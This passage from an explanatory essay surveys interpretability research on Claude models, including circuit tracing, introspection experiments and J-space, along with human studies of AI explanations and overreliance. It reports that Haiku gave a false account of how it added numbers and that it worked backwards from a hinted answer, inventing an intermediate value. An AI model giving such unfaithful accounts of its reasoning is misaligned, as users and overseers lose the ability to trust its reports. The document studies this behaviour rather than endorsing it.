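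They did the same with a medical case. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and severe pain in the upper right abdomen, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. Inside the model, features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never used the word. When they suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders that it had also represented as possible diagnoses. This was a textbook case. In other cases, many rules of thumb contributed to the answer at once, and some were less medically sound than others.

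Interventions can also show what a model has planned. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", Haiku activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the next line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such planned words in about half the poems they examined.

These tests provide better evidence than a heatmap because the researchers chose their labels first and the predictions could have failed. But their way of intervening holds part of the network fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

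### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To find out how Haiku does arithmetic, Lindsey and colleagues recorded its features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the model splits a sum like 36 + 59 into separate calculations that run at the same time.

The model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. In one, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for a total near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a total that ends in 5. Combining the approximate size with the last digit gives 95.

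The model needs a feature for that particular pair of digits because of how features compute. Each one adds up contributions from its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to detect directly that two numbers sum to 5. If a(x) is the contribution of the first number and b(y) that of the second, then

[a(1) + b(4)] + [a(2) + b(3)] = [a(1) + b(3)] + [a(2) + b(4)]

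because both sides contain the same four terms. If both totals on the left pass the threshold, at least one on the right must pass it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The model gets round this with intermediate features that work like memorised entries in an addition table.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The answer's approximate size stayed the same, but its last digit changed to the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 should likewise have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. So the model computes approximate size and last digit on separate paths, but the features' labels aren't enough to predict all of its answers.

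The label for the 6-and-9 feature did remain accurate outside arithmetic. The feature was active when the model had to predict the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Nothing in the circuit they describe corresponds to carrying. When they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

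Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Training adjusted the model's weights until they produced correct sums, by whatever method worked. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, where people describe the method they learned at school. Its explanation therefore draws on what people write about addition rather than on its own calculation, and a teacher who saw only "36 + 59 = 95" would guess the same method. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people, too, often explain their choices from general beliefs that any observer could apply.

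The model's explanation would still help a child who is learning to add, because carrying works, but it is a false account of what the model did. The researchers traced another such mismatch, in which Haiku worked backwards from a hinted answer and made up an intermediate value to fit it.

### What the tracing leaves out

All these examples are successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even then, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

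Some of the loss comes from the second network. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted it for the corresponding parts of an 18-layer research model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they had excluded prompts on which the model was very confident. When they draw a graph, they add a correction that makes the outputs match exactly. But nobody can interpret the correction, and the two systems may still compute the same output in different ways.

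Researchers then delete the less important features to make the graph readable. This typically leaves a tenth of the features, and the graph explains 20 per cent less of the model's behaviour. It often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Researchers sort the features by hand into a few groups and name each group, so the final diagram depends on their judgment at several points.

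Language models use a mechanism called attention to move information from one word to another. The method's graphs show what information moved but not why it moved there. For a French prompt that asked for the opposite of a word, one of the crucial interactions seemed to take place in the attention mechanism, so the graph could not show it.

These gaps matter to an auditor who wants to know whether a benefits chatbot counts foreign surnames against claimants. If she finds a feature for foreign surnames, and suppressing it turns refusals into approvals, she has strong evidence that the chatbot does. But the method may miss such a feature even if it exists. Lindsey and colleagues say that a search that found no problem would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe. Submitting the same file under two surnames takes less work and doesn't depend on anyone's labels for features, but it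 would not show how the surname affected the decision.

A later review on Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, argues more optimistically that existing tools, though imperfect, are good enough to answer many important questions, and that researchers should put more effort into using them. This is compatible with the warning to auditors, since a tool can be good at finding things even if it can't reliably rule them out.

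### Whether a model can detect its own internal states

A model that gives a false account of how it did a sum may still be able to report correctly on itself in other cases. Asking it questions cannot settle this alone, because its training text is full of people describing their thoughts, and it can imitate them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) avoids this problem by planting an internal state in the model and then asking the model about it.

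To inject the concept of constellations, for example, he recorded the model's activity just before it answered the request "Tell me about constellations". He then subtracted its average activity when other words replaced "constellations", which left a vector representing the concept. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the vector to its activity at one layer, and asked whether it detected anything.

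A response counted as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, correctly identified the concept, and reported the detection before mentioning the word. Without the last condition, the model could have inferred the concept from its own text. Another Claude model graded the responses.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 per cent of the time when Lindsey used the most favourable layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, the commercial models he tested produced no false detections. At low strength the model usually detected nothing, and at high strength the concept took over the response. With "ocean" injected, one response included a denial of any injected thought, followed by a remark that the ocean was calm.

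Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. An injected vector might make the model say yes to anything, so he injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally says no. It did not say yes more often. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming to detect it would be one way to do so. He therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. It still detected 18 per cent of the injections.

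Another experiment resembles the one in which Johansson and Hall handed people a photograph they had not chosen. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the conversation as if it were the model's reply, then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 normally said the word was an accident. But when he had injected the vector for "bread" into its activity before that point, it accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

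Even in the successful trials, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected a concept and identified it correctly. In one response the model added that it felt "a sudden awareness" of Orion and the Big Dipper, which may be embellishment. Lindsey requires a self-report to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and not to be inferred from the model's own output. The account of carrying the 1 fails the first requirement because it is inaccurate. He also requires the model to represent internally that it is in the state it reports, but his experiments give only indirect evidence that it does.

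Later work confirms the basic result. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. The ability was strongest in models that had undergone post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Lindsey, a co-author, had told Transformer, for *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, that the ability "emerged without training". Both statements can be true if nobody trained the models for this task but training for other purposes brought the ability out. In Lindsey's own tests, models without post-training reported detections no more often than their false alarm rate would predict.

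An injected vector is an artificial disturbance, and the prompt tells the model to look for one. When Lindsey asked the model only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had detected the injected concept. A caseworker who asks why a chatbot recommended refusing a claim wants it to identify which of many ordinary influences made the difference. The experiments don't test whether a model can do that.

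### Representations a model can put into words

If models can report some of their internal states, it would help to know which ones. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for finding them in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Its central quantity is

J = average of [∂h(final, t′) ÷ ∂h(layer, t)]

Here h(layer, t) is the vector at some middle layer while the model processes the token at position t, and h(final, t′) is the vector from which it predicts the next token, at that position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h(layer, t) would alter h(final, t′). Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts to pick out activity that makes the model more likely to produce a word such as "Spanish" in general, rather than in only one sentence. Applying J to the vector at a middle layer, followed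 by the model's normal output step, gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later.

They use the name J-space for the part of the model's activity that a few such words can describe. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), outside experts whom Anthropic invited to comment on the work, report in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in activity at any layer. Yet the model relies heavily on it in tasks that need several steps. When the researchers told Claude to calculate 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, although neither number appeared in the sentence.

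In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. When asked what language the passage was in, it answered "French", and when asked for the country's currency before the euro, it answered "franc". But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish. So the information it used to answer questions about the language was at least partly separate from what it used to write in the language.

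This separation might explain the addition case, if a model can report its intermediate results but not the routines that produce them. Dehaene and Naccache suggest such a link but note that nobody has documented it well enough. This explanation would also fit Ericsson and Simon's view of when people's reports are reliable.

The method can reveal assessments that the model does not write down. When the researchers gave Claude fabricated search results, words such as "fake" and "fraud" appeared in its J-space even when its answer did not use them. This could help an auditor who already suspects something. But the words alone do not explain the model's reasoning. "Fraud" in the J-space of a benefits chatbot could reflect suspicion of the claimant or only a standard fraud warning in the file.

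Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its conduct then improved in the same situations even when no one interrupted, and removing the new contents from its J-space largely undid the improvement. Peters had argued that people tend to live up to the reasons they give, whereas an explanation program has no effect on the model it explains. In this experiment, training a model in what to say about its conduct did affect the conduct. But the effect came from training, so it doesn't show that a model will keep to a reason it gives one claimant when it handles the next claim.

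According to the theory behind the work, people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, see many parallels with the J-space but also important differences. For instance, the human brain keeps a thought active by feeding signals back and forth between regions, and the model largely lacks this feedback. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results do not settle the question.

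The basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and in roughly the first third of the network the lists of words are mostly unreadable. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of language models, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, which makes it less likely that they are peculiar to Claude.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters

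Labels and lists of words can express only ideas that people already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that people lacked. They studied AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player.

Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that when it clearly preferred one, some concept explained the preference. They looked for a vector v such that

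v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ is the network's activity along the continuation it chose and z⁻ its activity along one it rejected. Of the vectors that met this condition, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which keeps irrelevant information out.

The researchers tested each of the resulting concepts by training an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checking whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1 per cent of the rest, because patterns from human games could describe those concepts just as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

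Four grandmasters, all among the best chess players in the world, took part in the experiment with people. One was rated between 2600 and 2700, and the others between 2700 and 2800. They first tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

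| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but by only five, three, two and one puzzles. The puzzles before and after were different and may not have been equally hard. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions. The researchers had included that comparison when they taught the weaker program, and unrelated positions helped it much less. Some of the grandmasters' gain could have come from general practice or from learning to expect odd moves.

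The players' comments make it more likely that they learned something specific. In one position, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which allowed White to sacrifice the queen later. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained what it provoked. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

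In this case, practice seems to have helped the player use an unfamiliar idea that no one had defined for him. Luring a pawn forward was already known in chess, but AlphaZero combined it with other ideas in a new way. Practice did not help with another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the concept, but in a later puzzle he rejected the right move because he thought Black had a good reply. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, so they could recognise an idea without trusting it enough to play it.

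Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ideas are much easier to check in chess than in science or medicine. They also relied on players skilled enough to generalise from a few examples. A loan officer could learn to predict a credit model's decisions by studying them in the same way, but she would have to wait years to see whether borrowers repaid their loans before she knew if what she had learned was sound. An applicant who sees only one decision would not have enough examples to learn this way.

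## Experiments with people who use a model's advice

A loan officer who uses a model gets its advice on the application in front of her, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide whether to follow the advice. She can rarely study the model's past decisions the way the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves. Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people make such decisions.

Most of these experiments have a similar design. Researchers choose cases whose right answers they know and divide participants at random into groups. One group decides alone, another sees a model's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. The researchers record how often people are right, how often they follow right advice, and how often they reject wrong advice. They call following wrong advice "overreliance".

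For yes-or-no decisions, these measures fit together as follows:

accuracy = (share of advice that is right × rate of following it) + (share that is wrong × rate of rejecting it)

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan files. An officer who sees only its advice follows it on 70 of those 80 files and rejects it on 10 of the other 20, so she gets 80 files right. With explanations, she follows it on 75 of the 80 but rejects it on only 5 of the 20. She still gets 80 right, so her accuracy alone would not reveal that she now follows the model on 15 of its mistakes instead of 10.

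### Seeing inside a simple model

Rudin recommends models that people can read. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether being able to read a model helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the sale prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up amounts for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but both versions predicted the same price for almost every flat.

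People who saw the amounts in the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than others followed an eight-feature black box. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model.

The researchers also made up a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see inside the model corrected this price less than people who could not, by about 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations (calculated from the test statistics). There was no significant difference in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference was nearly 0.4 standard deviations, but it was not significant among people who were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of rooms.

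Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the amounts distracted people from the odd layout. The warning's effect fits this explanation, but a warning tells people where to look, so it might help whatever the cause. The readable model did help the researchers, who could design a flat to fool it because they saw how much it added for a bathroom. An auditor could find weaknesses in the same way. The result is therefore weaker evidence against readable models than against expecting people to inspect a model's workings while they judge a case.

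### When the model is no better than the person

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier experiments that had seemed to show that explanations help, and found that the model was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 51 per cent right alone and 75 per cent with help, while the model got 87 per cent. Anything that makes people follow such a model more often will raise their score, even if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad.

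Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 completed each version of each task. Participants judged whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was positive, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model classified 84 per cent of the reviews correctly and answered 65 per cent of the LSAT questions correctly. Participants who had the model's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for reviews, chosen either by LIME or by an expert, and a short argument written by a person for LSAT questions.

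On the beer reviews, people averaged 82 per cent accuracy alone, 89 per cent with the model's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. The difference between the last two is less than 0.2 standard deviations and could be chance. Explanations produced no significant gain on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, they improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent even when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily spot most of its mistakes there.

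The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the model was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with it in those cases, but their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. They also had to know the right answer to benefit from doubting the model.

### Combining the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, which is roughly

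g = (average score in one condition − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

People with a model's help did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than the people alone or the model alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the model explained its advice made no significant difference to either comparison. The experiments varied widely in other ways, so explanations may still matter in some cases.

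The results depended heavily on whether people or the model did better alone. One set of experiments used the same design and a model with 73 per cent accuracy for three different tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds. On the reviews, people got 55 per cent right alone and 69 per cent with the model, which was still below the model's own 73 per cent. On the birds, they got 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the model, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice. If so, a loan officer would be least able to judge a model's advice on the decisions where she most needs help.

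An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and covered only generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

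That finding is exploratory because the researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways from those without. AI agents searched for and selected the studies and extracted the data, with only small human checks. Even if explanations caused the improvement, people may have followed good advice more often without catching more mistakes.

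### Explanations written by language models

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how persuasively a language model explains its advice. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Three of the four groups also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, with all three styles about equally long.

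The type of explanation accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy and about 3 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the model. People who were given explanations followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Persuasive text did not significantly reduce accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to. Their exploratory analyses suggest that the text may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

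Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a language model's usual explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues with 404 people, by contrast, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree less with a model's answers to medical questions and get more of the questions right. But if a model hedged every answer, these phrases would not help anyone tell which answers were wrong.

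Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text on problems that participants could not be expected to solve. They gave 125 high school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with DeepSeek-R1's answers, and asked them whether each answer was right. Half the answers were wrong, so the rejection rates below can be calculated from the other two columns.

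| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Full chain of thought | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support this only in part. The full chain of thought led people to accept many more right answers and hardly any more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy matched that of people who saw both sides. When people saw no explanation, 47 per cent of the answers they accepted were wrong, the highest share in any group. Each group judged only about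 100 wrong answers, so even a gap of ten percentage points could be due to chance.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people rejected 37.7 per cent of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, which is not a significant difference. Explanations did increase "appropriate reliance", but this measure combines rejecting wrong advice with following right advice, so the increase is not evidence that explanations helped people notice mistakes.

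*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a clearer benefit. People answering LSAT questions got 48.5 per cent right when they saw only a model's answers and 72.5 per cent when they also read a language model's explanations. With explanations, they agreed with more of the right answers (89.2 against 62.5 per cent) and corrected more of the wrong ones, though still fewer than half (47.5 against 27.5 per cent). These figures imply that the model was right 60 per cent of the time, so people who read the explanations did better than the model alone, and people who saw only its answers did worse than if they had copied them all.

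### What the reader has to know already

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, suggest why the results differ so much. They distinguish three things a person might understand about a case x: the right answer f(x), the model's answer g(x), and whether the model is wrong, z(x), which is 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x) and 0 otherwise. Methods such as LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from g alone.

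Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help someone predict a model's answer before seeing it. Once she has seen the answer, the explanation adds nothing about f(x) or z(x) unless she knows something about the task, because the explanation is statistically independent of the right answer, given the case and the model. Someone who knows nothing about the task can therefore do no better than follow the model.

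In one thought experiment, an alien who understands no human language has to sort news articles by topic. A model labels an article "sports", and the explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model connects this string of characters with that label, but not whether the article is about sport.

A human reader can do better because she knows what basketball is. Chen and colleagues call such knowledge intuition. An explanation can prompt her to ask whether the model used relevant information and used it sensibly. For example, a loan officer can reject advice that cites a missed payment if she knows it belongs to another customer with the same name. An explanation might also teach the reader something new.

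Intuition can also mislead. In one collection of reviews of Chicago hotels, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. The word was a useful clue because people who invented reviews were less likely to name a particular street or neighbourhood. A reader who dismissed it as irrelevant would have rejected good advice.

The proof assumes that the model's answer makes the best use of everything the model contains. A language model may not meet this assumption, because it can state a correct fact or step in its explanation and then draw the wrong conclusion from it. A reader who knows the subject could use that fact or step to find the right answer. The proof also considers a single case, whereas people who learn the right answer after each case might notice which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest giving people this information directly,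 for example by telling them how often the model is right when it relies on the word "Chicago".

Their experiment tested whether people's intuitions affect how readily they agree with a model. The researchers acknowledge that it did not test the theorems directly. They showed 242 people made-up profiles giving a person's age and education, with a simulated model's prediction of whether the person earned more than $50,000. For 106 participants, they renamed the features A and B, which gave participants little basis for intuition. This group agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the rest.

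The researchers also varied the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. The 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both agreed with the model 91 per cent of the time when the explanation cited education and 84 per cent when it cited age. People therefore judge explanations partly by what they already believe. But the experiment measured only agreement, so it does not show that judging explanations this way makes people more accurate.

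### When checking is cheap

Relevant knowledge helps only if people take the trouble to use it. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh that effort against what they stand to gain. Put simply, checking is worthwhile if

chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

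In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the model was wrong 16 per cent of the time and each correct decision earned 5 cents. Leaving aside the bonuses for high total scores, checking the model's advice on a review could earn a person at most 0.8 cents on average, so people who accepted the advice without much thought may have been sensible to do so.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their argument with 731 people who had to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to use. People need a while to find a route through a large maze, but they can quickly see when a marked route runs into a wall. The amount of money at stake also affected how much people relied on the AI.

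Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld concluded more broadly in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations help people decide only as far as they let people verify the advice, and that most explanations don't let them do so. This could explain the good result with LSAT questions, since each question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, without success, but their explanations were at most two sentences long and argued for whichever answer the model had chosen, even a wrong one.

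Links to sources can also make answers easier to check. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. But both made people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) notes that search services increasingly provide both explanations and sources.

A loan officer can quickly check a missed payment against the applicant's bank statements, but she cannot check from her desk whether people who move house often are more likely to default. If a chatbot writes three paragraphs on why a claimant's evidence is weak, a caseworker has to reread the file to check them, which the chatbot was supposed to make unnecessary.

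### Why a sense of understanding is a poor measure

People's opinions of whether an explanation helped them can differ from its measured effect. Bansal and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's assistance had been useful. For beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw expert-chosen highlights said yes, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the model's answer and confidence. The gap was similar for the other two tasks. However, the highlights had not made people significantly more accurate.

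People can also undervalue useful aids. According to *Is That Clear?*, measures that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance even though people rate them less favourably. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study rated chains of thought and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, but those who read the full chain of thought judged the answers as accurately as any other group.

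People often feel they understand something until they are tested on it. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain how the devices worked. Someone who reads a fluent explanation from a language model doesn't have to try to explain the subject themselves.

Researchers can ask people to predict a model's output for a new case. This tests whether people understand the model, but not whether they can tell when it is wrong. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first two experiments, the people who were best at predicting the model's prices were no better at correcting its mistake about a flat with three bathrooms. Researchers who want to know whether an explanation protects people from a model's mistakes have to include some mistakes and count how many of them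 people catch.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most participants in these experiments were online workers making quick decisions for small payments, not loan officers or caseworkers. Bansal and colleagues' participants spent about 17 seconds on each review. The researchers left out ambiguous reviews so that they could score the decisions, and they told participants after each decision whether it was right. Loan officers routinely handle ambiguous files and don't find out so quickly whether they were right.

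She also has advantages that the participants lacked. She knows the subject, can phone the applicant or ask a colleague, and may have to answer for her decision. On Chen and colleagues' account, her knowledge should make explanations more useful to her. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, online workers gained less from AI than other participants did.

Other features of real work may make overreliance worse. Half of the answers in Palod and colleagues' experiment were wrong, which gave participants a good reason to stay alert. If a bank's model is wrong about one file in fifty, a busy officer who checks each recommendation will seldom find a mistake. Participants lost a few cents when they missed a mistake, whereas an officer's mistake often harms the applicant instead of the officer.

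*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) studied counsellors at six job centres in a European country as they assessed newly unemployed people's risk of staying out of work for a year or more. An algorithm suggested a low, medium or high risk, which the counsellor could accept or change. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest. Counsellors then rated their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5.

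Counsellors became relatively more confident when the explanation cited features that they considered strong causes of long unemployment. With only three centres in each group, differences between centres could have affected the result, although the researchers think this highly unlikely. The result concerns confidence, so it does not show that the assessments got worse. But it suggests that experience can make an explanation more persuasive than it should be. A counsellor who believes that people over 56 struggle to find work may feel surer of a high-risk rating when SHAP cites age. But the SHAP explanation shows only that the algorithm used age, which is not independent evidence that she is right about older people.

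## Experiments and surveys with people who are judged by a system

The job-centre counsellors could change the algorithm's rating, but the unemployed people it rated could only accept or challenge it. They would need an explanation mainly to decide which to do. Researchers have seldom studied people in that position. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on anyone whose own legal matter had gone through an AI-assisted process. In most experiments, researchers instead ask volunteers to imagine that a system has judged them.

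### Explaining a lost court case

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with help from an AI. Some read how the AI worked (a process explanation), some read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation.

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* reports average ratings on seven-point scales. Cognitive trust, meaning confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, meaning emotional confidence in the process, was 2.72 without and 3.60 with. The intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with a process explanation and 4.33 with an outcome explanation. The midpoint is 4, so even people who got an explanation leaned slightly towards appealing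 on average.

The researchers think explanations build trust by making the process feel fair. Participants' sense that the court respected them mattered most, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship between explanation and trust. This estimate is less certain than the differences between the groups, because the researchers could decide who got an explanation but not who felt respected.

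Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia suggest a different reason in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. People in their study thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, apparently more because they expected humans to be more accurate and thorough than because they doubted that an AI would give litigants a say. The gap narrowed when the AI's decisions were easier to interpret. The reason matters because a false explanation can show respect if it is courteous, but it is no evidence that the ruling was accurate.

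### Justified acceptance and reassurance

An explanation that reduces appeals can help people by showing them that a ruling is sound, which saves them a pointless appeal. It can also harm them by leading them to accept a mistaken ruling and lose the chance to correct it. Acceptance is justified when it depends on whether the ruling is sound, so an explanation that makes people less inclined to appeal sound and mistaken rulings alike only reassures them.

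To tell these apart, researchers have to vary the soundness of the ruling as well as the explanation. Let A be the average intention to appeal. The explanation's contribution to people's judgement is then

[A(flawed, explained) − A(sound, explained)] − [A(flawed, unexplained) − A(sound, unexplained)]

Some invented figures show how this works:

| Ruling | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Informative explanation |
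|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| Flawed | 5.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The reassuring explanation scores 0 and the informative one 1.8. But if half the rulings were flawed, the average intention to appeal would be 4.4 with either explanation.

The Dublin groups differed only in the explanation they received, so the study cannot separate the two effects. Its figures suggest, though, that reassurance played a large part. Explaining how the AI works reveals little about the particular ruling, yet it lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, nearly as much as explaining how the AI reached its recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. Knowing how a system works may be a good reason to trust it in general, but it is a weaker reason to give up an appeal, since a reliable system still makes some mistakes.

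In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. The Dublin study measured people's trust and what they said they would do, but not whether the court's AI deserved their trust.

### What makes a decision feel fair

The insurance explanations quoted earlier, including the story of Claire, come from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018). The researchers wrote fictional cases in which a computer had refused someone a loan, a promotion or cheap insurance, frozen a bank account, or moved a passenger off an overbooked flight. Participants rated whether they understood the process, whether its factors were appropriate, whether it was fair, and whether the person deserved the outcome.

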